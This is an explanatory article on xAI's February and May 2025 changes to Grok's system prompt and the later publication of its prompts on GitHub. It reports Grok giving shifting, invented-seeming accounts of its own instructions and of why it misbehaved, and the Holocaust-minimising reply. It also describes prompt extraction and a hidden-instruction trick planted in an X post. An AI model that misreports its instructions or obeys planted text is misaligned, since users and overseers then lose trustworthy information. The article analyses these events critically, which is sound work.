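# xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt and the publication of its prompts on GitHub

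## What is a system prompt, and how can one edit change what Grok tells everyone?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It runs in its own apps and inside X, Musk's social network (formerly Twitter). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI in July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October, Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). In February and again in May 2025, when it was still called xAI, the company blamed odd behavior by Grok on a change that an employee had made to its instructions without approval. After the second incident, it began to publish those instructions. Engineers call them the system prompt, and most users never see them.

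### The text that a model reads

A system prompt is the set of written instructions that a chatbot receives from its operator before the user's message. It typically covers the assistant's name and manner, the tools it may use, how to format its answers and which requests to refuse. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies, the great majority of them leaked or reconstructed, and sorted the wording with a simple classifier. About 58 percent of the words concerned tools and procedures, and about 5 percent concerned safety policy. These shares are rough because the classifier got only 35 of 48 sample passages right.

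The system prompt applies to every conversation, while a user's message applies only to the conversation it is sent in. Developers train the model to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), the operator has ruled out copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. The model should refuse, but it may not. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve.

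The instructions have no private channel into the model. Software joins them to everything else and sends one long text, which the model then continues a word or part of a word at a time. *A Tool-Augmented, GPT-4 Chatbot for Real-Time Repository Data Analysis* (2026) writes the complete input of a small chatbot as a formula, which in words is

input = {system messages, the user's earlier questions, the latest question}

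Apart from this input, the model has only its weights to go on, the very large set of numbers that training has fixed.

An edit to the system prompt takes effect quickly because the prompt is separate from the model's weights. Retraining would mean adjusting those weights and then testing the result. The operator's software adds the system prompt to every request, so once someone changes the live text, the next request from any user sends the new wording to the same model. A company can introduce the change in stages, but the mechanism doesn't require this.

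Retraining a model takes far longer than editing a prompt. On May 25, 2026 Musk wrote, in a post that PCW Plus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* reproduces, that a new Grok model had finished its main training. Two further rounds of training lay ahead or were under way, and he expected public release in two to three weeks. OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT in spring 2025 allows a closer comparison, because the company tried to fix the same fault with both a prompt edit and a change of model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update of April 25 had made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the changed passage of the prompt. Training a corrected model would have taken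 longer than restoring one that already existed.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts on X that called on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Over the three months of their study, Grok answered about 62 percent of such posts. If that rate held in the August week, Grok wrote about 4.4 million replies, or about 26,000 an hour, and would have written roughly 100,000 while a four-hour edit was in place. Half of the replies the study tracked had 20 views or fewer after two days, so an edit's reach comes from the number of replies.

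### How a reply by @grok comes together

The reply bot is the @grok account on X, which answers public posts. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street, a second person objects that the picture is ten years old, and a third asks underneath, "@grok is this true?" The question can't be answered without context, so software has to fetch the photograph and the objection and add them to it. Grok may then run a search. According to X's help page, it decides for itself whether to search public posts and the web. Anything it finds comes back as more text.

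All of this goes into a prompt template, a file with blanks and conditions. Software fills in the blanks, applies the conditions, and sends the completed text to the model. The model's answer then appears under the question as a post from @grok.

The reply bot's template of May 2025 shows part of this scheme. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces four templates that xAI released that month. The one for the reply bot has a blank for the user's question and another for an "analysis" of the post. Most of xAI's instructions come below the blanks, including to answer in the language of the question, stay within 750 characters and treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search. The model therefore writes its reply from notes prepared in an earlier step. The template has no blank for the thread, which presumably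 goes into that earlier step, and none of the four files is labelled as belonging to that step. The order is also less tidy than the textbook definition suggests, because the user's question sits in the middle of the operator's text.

Because everything Grok reads ends up in one text, strangers can also influence a reply. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense keyword on X together with a disguised request for a haiku. When given the keyword, Grok found the post and wrote the haiku (Willison, 2026). Nobody at xAI had changed anything. One strange answer is therefore weak evidence of an altered system prompt. The evidence is much stronger when the same strange subject appears in answers to many unrelated questions. Users saw this in May 2025, when Grok responded to questions about baseball and video games with commentary on violence against white South African farmers (Newsday,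 2025).

### Why the file and the text can differ

Here is an invented template for a garden shop's chatbot. Words in capitals are blanks, and the third line is a condition.

```
You answer questions for a garden shop.
Today is DAY.
If there is a sale: mention the discount on roses.
NOTICE
```

On a Tuesday with no sale and an empty notice, the model receives this:

```
You answer questions for a garden shop.
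Today is Tuesday.
```

Half the file is left out. When the manager turns on the sale, every customer starts to hear about roses, although nobody has edited the template. If an employee types "Say that the shop across the road has closed" into the notice, the model receives a sentence that appears nowhere in the file.

Grok's real templates have the same features. In Volcengine's copy of the chat assistant's May 2025 file, a line about searching the web appears only when search is on, and the word "tapping" is used for people on phones and "clicking" for people on computers. Another blank is named "dynamic_prompt", but the file doesn't show what goes into it. Willison noted that in late 2024, Grok's system prompt also included personal details, opening with the user's name, handle and location.

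Anyone running one of these templates must first fill in its blanks. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers reused the template behind X's "Explain this post" button. They inserted the address of each post, set the number of bullet points to three to match the feature on X, and switched citations off. Switching citations off removes a line in the published file that reminds Grok to follow a citation guide "as previously instructed", so the live service presumably gives Grok earlier instructions that are not in this file.

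The published prompt is the prompt text that xAI has put in its public GitHub repository. The deployed prompt is the full text that the model receives in the live service, after the blanks are filled in and the conditions are settled. A published prompt can be genuine and still be a small part of the deployed one. Patsakis and colleagues compared the official prompts of five of Anthropic's Claude models with leaked versions. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, between 76 and 94 percent of the official wording, measured in runs of five words, also appeared in the leaked file, and most of the text missing from the official versions concerned tools. Nobody outside Anthropic can vouch for the leaked files, and the comparison doesn't cover xAI, but a company could leave a gap that large without acting in bad faith.

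### Several products called Grok

Grok's chat assistant, which holds private conversations on grok.com, on X and in phone apps, has a different prompt from the reply bot. The reply bot's May 2025 template includes an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The chat assistant's template from the same month has no such instruction. Much of it covers which apps offer Grok and where to send people who ask about subscription prices.

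Other products have their own prompts. The "Explain this post" button opens a chat window that uses the template already described, and DeepSearch, a mode for longer research questions, uses another. Grok also offers characters to talk to, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported separate instructions for a romantic companion, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Grok Build, a programming tool, has one prompt for the main program and another for the helper agents it starts. Willison noticed that only the helpers' prompt forbids revealing its contents.

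A change to one prompt can leave the rest of Grok as it was. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the May 2025 change was to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X". Someone who asked the chat assistant the same questions that day might have seen nothing wrong, and would have learned little about the reply bot.

### Recording a change and putting it live

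A repository stores files and a history of changes to them. xAI's public repository is grok-prompts, and xAI's GitHub page describes its contents as prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes an author name, a date and the altered lines, so readers can compare the old and new wording. In July 2025, after users caught Grok looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI made a commit that added an instruction that answers must "stem from your independent analysis". Willison reported that a separate commit addressed a different fault in a different file.

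A public repository shows only as much of its history as the owner chooses to publish. When xAI publicly released Grok Build's code in July 2026, the repository held everything in a single commit, so outsiders could not see how its prompts had developed.

People who do not have permission to change a repository can suggest a change by opening a pull request. Someone with permission can then accept the change, or "merge" it, into the main version. Teams often use pull requests among themselves too, so that colleagues can read a change before it takes effect. Under a review requirement, a change cannot go live until a second person has approved it. This works only if the requirement covers every way that text can reach the live service. If employees need approval to edit a file in the repository but can paste new wording straight into the running system, they can still change the chatbot's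 instructions without review.

Recording a change and putting it live are separate steps. Some companies link them, so that the live service always takes its text from the latest approved commit. xAI did not do this with its public repository, grok-prompts, in July 2025. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) described the company's updates there as manual and urged it to automate them. New wording can therefore appear on GitHub before the service uses it, or run in the service for days before anyone copies it to GitHub. If an employee edits only the live text, grok-prompts does not change.

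## What was changed in February and May 2025, and do xAI's explanations hold up?

Users discovered the February and May edits by reading Grok's answers. Neither edit could have shown up in the grok-prompts repository, because xAI opened it only after the second one. xAI then confirmed that someone had changed a prompt, which fits what users had seen. Who made each change and why is much less certain, because the public has only xAI's word for it, and in May xAI said almost nothing about either.

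### February: the instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025. Within days, users posted screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI's quick fix was a line in the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*). Grok was also telling people that Musk was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

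By February 23, users had noticed a new sentence in Grok's search instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to screenshots from an X user who posts about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls. Extracting the sentence seems to have taken little skill. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, describes an archived conversation in which Grok named the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and shared the instructions it was following because someone asked it to. Getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt is called prompt extraction, and the result may be incomplete or invented.

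The sentence was an instruction to Grok to disregard some of its search results. It didn't stop Grok from naming Musk. In the archived conversation, Grok wrote that it lacked the data for a definite answer but that Musk was "a notable contender", given his reach and influence. An edit like this is hard to spot from the answers alone, because a vaguer answer looks like ordinary caution.

Babuschkin wrote on X the same day that an employee had pushed the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to him, xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and Musk "was not involved at any point". He also said, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should". Jones reports that Babuschkin said the employee would not lose their job.

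These posts leave it unclear how the sentence got past the employee's colleagues. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Babuschkin's complaint about confirmation suggests that they could. But The Decoder reported that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live. xAI did not say whether the employee had skipped review or reviewers had overlooked the line.

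The claim that the system was working also needs qualifying. Babuschkin wrote that he was glad xAI was keeping its prompts open, but in February 2025 that meant only that Grok would recite its instructions if someone asked in the right way. The prompt included an instruction never to display them. Babuschkin said this line was there to keep Grok from pasting its instructions into replies by accident, which is plausible. Even so, xAI caught the change only because outsiders happened to ask about a subject it affected. In the posts that news outlets quoted, Babuschkin didn't say when the employee had made the change, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether it ran for hours or days.

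Euronews, for which Jones was writing, checked whether the sentence had been removed. When asked who spread the most disinformation on X, Grok now answered "Elon Musk" without hedging. This is decent evidence of the removal, since the answer had changed as one would expect. Jones also reports Grok's statement that it no longer had such an instruction, which is much weaker evidence. When asked whether it had ever had one, Grok first answered no and then called the episode "a blip". xAI did not answer Euronews's questions.

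The unhedged answer did not last. On April 13, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other means, such as further training or adjusting the model's word probabilities. That is an inference from one outlet's tests, and Grok's answers vary with wording and chance. But it does point to a limit of the February repair, which removed a sentence from the prompt but left open whether other controls could affect Grok's answers. When someone called on xAI to be open about those controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

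The sequence of events gives some support to Babuschkin's account of the motive. xAI had just used the prompt to suppress one embarrassing answer about Musk and Trump, and had said so publicly. An employee who then used it to suppress another might well have acted without orders, thinking this was how the company handled such answers. The sequence also makes the remark about OpenAI's culture look weak, because xAI had used the same method that week. The denial of Musk's involvement is harder to assess, because it comes from a cofounder speaking for Musk's company and xAI released no record of the change that would let others check it.

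### May: one subject under every post

The second incident came just after the Trump administration admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees, who Trump claimed were fleeing a genocide. Courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed that claim. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted it for years. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that on May 13 Musk shared a video of white crosses along a road, posted by someone who said that each stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses, known as the Witkruis Monument, commemorate farmers of every race.

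The next day, the reply bot began to bring up South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from the Westminster dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a paragraph about white genocide and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, reproduce a reply to someone who wanted a message from Pope Leo XIV explained in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok gave advice to drop one's weapons and build a base, then abruptly began discussing attacks on farmers. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, records that a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got an answer that did not mention baseball.

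Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report Newsday carried, that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response. Golbeck's reason was that a chatbot's replies normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points whatever the user had asked. Golbeck guessed that whoever did it had also made a mistake that made the material come up far more often than intended.

In most of the published replies, Grok did not endorse the genocide claim. It called the claim "highly debated" or "highly controversial", mentioned farm attacks and the song, and often added that South African courts had rejected the idea. In one reply, Grok said it remained skeptical of both narratives. So the edit, whatever its wording, made Grok raise the subject far more reliably than it made Grok endorse the claim. If the edit had affected only answers about South Africa, it could have tilted them for a long time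 before anyone noticed.

The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Deleting them may have been a sensible way to limit the damage, but it also removed the best public record of when the behavior started, how often it occurred and when it ended. Mostly screenshots remain, and reporters could not verify some of them.

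xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday, May 15, it posted a statement of about 200 words, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints in full. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, xAI wrote, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy and values. Someone had "circumvented" the existing code review for prompt changes. xAI had carried out "a thorough investigation", and it promised to publish its prompts, tighten review and set up a monitoring team.

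There are good reasons to accept xAI's central claim that an edit to the prompt caused the behavior. Before xAI had explained anything, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like a bug from a recently applied patch. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the obvious tool for anyone who wanted to change a bot's output fast and did not care what else it affected. Other techniques can also make a model keep returning to one subject. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, but its engineers had to locate the activity inside the model that corresponds to the bridge and then amplify it, which takes much more work than typing a sentence. Grok's behavior appeared overnight and disappeared the same day, as one would expect if someone had edited the prompt.

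### Grok's account of its own instructions

xAI has not released the words that someone added on May 14. The text most often quoted in their place came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, asked for the system prompt and received what Grok called a verbatim copy. It told Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, to treat the chant as racially motivated, and to make sure that answers reflected this view "even if the query is unrelated". Grok added that the instruction dated from that Wednesday. Tufekci warned that the whole thing could be a hallucination, meaning a fluent invention.

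The warning was sound. A language model asked for its instructions produces the text that seems most likely to follow the request. That text may be a copy of the prompt, if there is one to copy, or it may be a reconstruction. On May 14 Grok had plenty of material for a reconstruction, because it can search X and X was filling up with posts about its behavior. Landymore notes in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that in one exchange Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, so in that conversation at least, it was repeating a theory it had found in those sources.

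The date is suspicious as well. A prompt does not normally record who wrote each line and when, so nothing in the instructions would have shown the model that one of them was new. The phrase about unrelated queries is also odd, because it describes exactly the malfunction people were complaining about. Someone who wanted to shift opinion quietly would have had little reason to write it, though a careless or hostile editor might have. And if Grok had been instructed to accept the narrative as real, most of its replies should have sounded more convinced than they did, unless its training worked strongly against the instruction.

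Grok's explanations also changed. Its reply to Fortune gave the cause as an instruction from "my creators at xAI". After the company's statement appeared, it referred to "some rogue employee", and its reply to CNN added that recent discussions on X or its training data might have influenced its answers. These explanations follow the news fairly closely, and none includes anything an outsider could check.

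Colin Fraser, a data scientist who worked on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that the quoted wording was real but thought it described roughly what had happened. He believed xAI had put the instruction into a separate program that searches the web and X and gives Grok a "Post Analysis" to work from. Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. Fraser's theory would explain both Grok's behavior and the difficulty of extracting the text, because Grok would receive slanted notes without the instruction appearing in its system prompt.

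The reply bot's template has a blank for an analysis written in an earlier step, which makes this more credible but doesn't prove that anyone edited that step. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" could mean the main template or, loosely, any text in the chain behind a reply. The actual wording hasn't been published, so the question remains open.

Grok also revealed the February sentence, which was genuine. Babuschkin confirmed it and said that xAI had removed it, after which Grok's answers changed. In May, by contrast, xAI confirmed an edit but neither confirmed nor denied the wording that Tufekci had obtained. Her screenshot is therefore useful evidence of the edit's subject, which the replies had already made plain, but weak evidence of its wording or author.

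### The Holocaust reply

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that mainstream sources put the number at six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". It added that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The six million figure rests on abundant evidence, including the Nazis' own records. The US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

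As far as the record shows, xAI did not blame this reply on the edit of May 14, though accounts differ. The explanation came from Grok itself. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a May 16 reply in which Grok attributed its skepticism to "an unauthorized change to my programming", and The Independent (2025) also attributes the phrase "programming error" to the bot. The confusion probably comes from another reply, quoted by Futurism (2025), in which Grok wrote that xAI had corrected the problem by May 15, "stating it was a rogue employee's action". xAI's own statement does not mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the edit and the Holocaust answer were connected.

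The dates also cast doubt on Grok's explanation. Grok wrote that xAI had fixed the change by May 15, but it gave the offending answer that same day, after the outbursts about South Africa had died down. The edit could still be responsible if xAI removed it in stages, or if the Holocaust question came in before the repair was complete. xAI did not say when it made the repair, so both remain possible.

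Another possible cause of the Holocaust reply is the ordinary prompt, with its lines about extreme skepticism and mainstream media, which Newsday found on GitHub that Thursday. The reply reads like a literal application of those lines. If they were already live when the question came in, approved wording could have produced the answer without a rogue edit. The Decoder suggested instead that the May 14 edit itself had told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, but the evidence for that seems to be Grok's own statements. On the public evidence, the approved prompt is at least as likely a cause, and a more awkward one for xAI. By May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

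### What xAI disclosed

News reports widely described xAI's May statement as blaming an employee. The Associated Press wrote that an employee had made the change. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributed the words "rogue employee" to xAI, although the only source it quotes for them is a reply by Grok. xAI's statement did not say who made the change, and Gizmodo quickly noted that the company had not explicitly blamed an employee. But xAI did promise to make sure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that an employee was responsible, so it is fair to read the statement that way.

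CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed the person and whether it would identify them. Fortune asked who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction. Neither outlet had received an answer by the time it published.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its report on the April update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. The new model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not included a test for flattery.

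| | xAI, February | xAI, May | OpenAI, April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | An unnamed employee, formerly at OpenAI | No author given | The company, which launched despite testers' doubts |
| What changed | Babuschkin confirmed the sentence that users had found | "A specific response on a political topic" | Several changes to training, including a signal from user ratings |
| How it got past review | The employee asked nobody; reviewers reportedly missed it | Someone "circumvented" review, by means not given | Tests looked good, and none measured flattery |
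| How long it ran | No times given; reversed once users noticed | From about 3:15 AM on May 14; no end time | Rollout April 24 to 25; rollback began April 28 and took about 24 hours |
| Consequences for staff | The employee would stay | No answer | None mentioned |

The comparison is not entirely fair to xAI. OpenAI was describing a decision it had made openly through its normal process, so it had nobody to protect or accuse. A company that suspects an employee of misconduct may have legal reasons not to discuss that person, and it may not want to disclose a security weakness before fixing it. OpenAI's report is also its own account of events, offered as an "early assessment", and OpenAI did not identify in it who overruled the testers.

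But these excuses cover only part of what xAI withheld. It could have published the added sentence and the time it was removed without exposing anyone. Outsiders could then have tested the edited prompt through xAI's paid developer interface to see whether Grok gave the same replies, and used the removal time to judge whether the Holocaust answer belonged to the same incident. xAI probably knew both facts. It dated the edit to within minutes, which suggests that it had a log, and such logs usually also record which account made a change.

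### Who wanted the May change?

VentureBeat listed as possibilities a politically motivated stunt, a disgruntled employee making a statement, or an experiment that went wrong. All of them involve someone acting alone, which xAI's statement also suggests. The February incident gives this idea some support, because if Babuschkin's account is right, a single employee had already changed the prompt without asking anyone. The clumsiness of the result also fits, since a colleague who tried the new wording on two or three ordinary questions would have seen the problem at once. But a change hurriedly ordered by an executive could just as easily have gone untested. No one has come forward as the employee, and xAI has offered no motive.

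An employee might also have acted alone to help Musk. Gizmodo thought it entirely possible that workers at xAI had seen Grok contradict Musk about the crosses and wanted to tilt the bot in his favor. In February, the employee Babuschkin described had also edited the prompt in the belief that it would help, and that edit had protected Musk. The timing suggests a link, since the contradiction came on May 13 and the edit early on May 14. But Grok had been contradicting Musk for months on subjects such as immigration, and the refugee story had made South Africa topical that week, so anyone with strong views might have chosen it, including someone who wanted to make Musk look ridiculous.

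The instruction may also have come from Musk. He had the motive, and Grok had just corrected him in public. He also has a history of demanding technical changes for personal reasons. Platformer reported in 2023 that he had flown back to Twitter's headquarters, angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn 29 million impressions and his own only 9 million, and that engineers had then altered the site's algorithm to promote his posts. Gizmodo pointed out that the change, made at 3:15 AM in California, came during the day for Musk, who was in the Middle East with Trump. It was 1:15 PM in Qatar, and a tracker of his private jet suggested that he was about to land in Doha.

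That calculation removes the objection that Musk would have been asleep, but it doesn't connect him with the edit. Millions of other people were awake at that moment, probably including some of xAI's engineers. Gizmodo wrote that "we don't have proof that Musk was involved".

Grok itself offered a counterargument when Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked it whether the rogue employee was Musk. It replied that the "big boss" would not need to sneak around. Grok's reply is worthless as evidence, but the argument has some force, because xAI did later move Grok in directions Musk wanted through its regular prompts, which suggests he had little need to evade review. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes a newspaper analysis from September 2025. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts and found that the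 changes favored conservative positions, sometimes directly after Musk had complained.

Still, the argument assumes that Musk would have used those channels on May 14. A message from the owner to a single engineer could also bypass review, and the company might then call the change unauthorized because nobody had approved it in the required way. xAI's May statement does not rule this out. Babuschkin had denied Musk's involvement outright in February, but the May statement does not mention Musk. The omission proves nothing, since companies often leave such things out, but it means xAI gave no account of Musk's role that could be tested.

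Former employees have since described how xAI generally made decisions. One told The Verge, for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (February 2026), that the company settled many questions about what to release in a group chat that included Musk and all staff. Another said Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In a company run this way, an informal request from Musk, or an employee's guess at what he would like, could reach the live product quickly. Neither article identifies Musk or anyone else as the person who made the May 14 change.

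Of these explanations, the one that needs the fewest extra assumptions is that an employee acted on what they took to be Musk's wishes, because xAI had described almost exactly that in February. This is a judgment about plausibility, and a single line from xAI's logs could overturn it, but no court filing or former employee appears to have revealed one. When SpaceX listed Grok's "spicy" mode among the risks for investors in its stock offering in May 2026, PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* attributed the South African episode to "an unauthorised modification", the phrase xAI had used a year before.

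## What did xAI promise, and what did it put on GitHub?

More than half of xAI's May statement dealt with what the company would do next. In the text that VentureBeat reprinted, this came to three promises:

1. xAI would publish its Grok system prompts "openly on GitHub", starting at once. The public could review them and "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok".
2. xAI would introduce "additional checks and measures" so that its employees could not modify the prompt without review.
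3. xAI was setting up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The first files were on GitHub that same Thursday.

### What the wording commits xAI to

Outsiders can check only whether xAI publishes its prompts. Review and monitoring happen inside the company, and in its statement xAI did not say when either would start, what the checks would involve or how large the monitoring team would be. The DeepLearning.AI article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that xAI had "added unspecified checks", but xAI's statement only promised to add them.

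Some reports also made xAI's promise to publish sound broader than it was. The Decoder wrote that xAI would release all its system prompts, but xAI didn't use the word "all" in its promise. A TechCrunch report, copied in aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, also mentioned a changelog, which isn't in xAI's statement. TechCrunch may have meant the history that any GitHub repository keeps.

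xAI offered to let the public give feedback on prompt changes, but did not say whether people would see a change before or after it went live. If they saw it only afterwards, they would have no chance to prevent a mistake and could only ask xAI to undo it. The company also did not promise to reply to feedback.

The monitoring team was to watch Grok's answers. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the team as an addition to automatic mechanisms that detect changes, but in its sentence about the team, xAI wrote of "incidents with Grok's answers" and did not mention an alarm on the prompt. Such an alarm would go off when somebody edited the prompt, while a team that reads answers can act only after Grok has given some bad ones. Such a team would probably have helped a great deal on May 14, because the replies were plainly off the subject. It would have been much less useful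 against the subtler edit in February.

The review and the monitoring were meant to protect Grok from xAI's own staff. But Golbeck, the computer scientist who had tested the bot with a dog show photograph, said in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday that it was "awfully easy for the people who are in charge" of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth those systems give. Of the three promises, only publication bears on that worry, because it would let the public read wording that xAI's management had approved.

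### The first four files

Volcengine's May 16 post gives the names and full text of the four files in grok-prompts. A second post on the same site, *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, reproduced them later that month with the same English wording.

| File | Product | What the software fills in | How to handle disputed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok3_official0330_p1.j2 | Chat assistant on grok.com and X | The date, the user's own preferences, an unexplained "dynamic_prompt" | No instruction |
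| default_deepsearch_final_summarizer_prompt.j2 | DeepSearch | The question, finished research notes, the time and the language | Hedge, and be "diplomatic and empathetic to all sides" |
| grok_analyze_button.j2 | "Explain this post" on X | The post's address and the number of bullet points | Challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary", but stay objective |
| ask_grok_summarizer.j2 | Reply bot | The question and a finished analysis of the post | Be "balanced and neutral", and also "extremely skeptical" |

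The ending ".j2" stands for Jinja2, a template language used mostly with Python. In these files, "{{ }}" marks a blank to be filled in, and "{% %}" encloses a condition. The "0330" in the first file name looks like the date March 30, which would place that version between the two incidents, though xAI doesn't explain its file names.

Because xAI released the templates with their conditions, a careful reader can find mistakes in them. The chat assistant's file and the DeepSearch file both contain a warning that Grok 3.5 is not yet available to anyone. The warning always applies in the chat assistant's file, but in the DeepSearch file it is inside a condition about live financial data, so Grok apparently receives it only after looking up a stock or cryptocurrency price. This is almost certainly a mistake, and public feedback could help xAI catch errors like it.

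The repository's introduction covered the prompts for the chat assistant and for various features on X and grok.com. According to the second Volcengine post, xAI said there that it would update them regularly. This is a weaker commitment than the one in the May statement. xAI could change a prompt five times in a month, upload only the last version at the end, and still be updating regularly, but the public would have had no chance to comment on the first four changes.

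People can give feedback by opening an issue (a public comment or bug report) or a pull request (a proposed change to the wording). In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests for grok-prompts. These counts exclude any that xAI had already closed, so the backlog alone doesn't prove that the company was ignoring people. About a year after the launch, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatically written profile, rated the repository's responsiveness as "inactive".

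The same GitHub page lists the licence as version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone may copy and change the files, but people who distribute a modified version, or run one as an online service, have to share their changes on the same terms. This is stricter than the Apache licence on xAI's other code there. The licence doesn't oblige xAI to reveal what its own service runs, because xAI doesn't need a licence to use text it owns.

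### Instructions about what to believe

heise online, a German technology news site, looked at the release and found essentially technical instructions, with no evidence of any influence on content. On the narrow question of political subjects, this is right. None of the four files mentions South Africa, Musk or Trump. But The Decoder reported that the prompt had been restored to its previous version, so heise online was reading text from which xAI had already removed the disputed edit. Its finding says very little about what the reply bot was told on May 14.

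The files include an instruction about which sources Grok should believe, so "technical" is too generous a description of them as a whole. The Verge's report on the release, which appears on techyes as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, put that instruction's words "extremely skeptical" directly under the headline. The instruction could affect Grok's answers on almost any contested subject.

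The line is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the reply bot's prompt. The file tells Grok to write its answer from the analysis it has received, but adds that the results "are NOT your beliefs". Its beliefs are supposed to be truth-seeking and neutrality, but neither is enough to establish how many people died in a war or whether a photograph is real. When Grok doubts the analysis, it has to fall back on what it learned in training or on a general suspicion of official figures. Another line sensibly tells Grok to express uncertainty when it is unsure, but it follows an instruction that makes Grok unsure more often.

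xAI took a similar attitude in its prompt file for "Explain this post", which it wrote to elicit "truthful and based insights". In internet slang, "based" is praise for someone who holds an unfashionable opinion and doesn't apologize for it. Volcengine's Chinese translation charitably renders the word as "well-founded". In the next line, xAI asks for scientific studies and gives priority to peer-reviewed research, which can conflict with a preference for unfashionable opinions.

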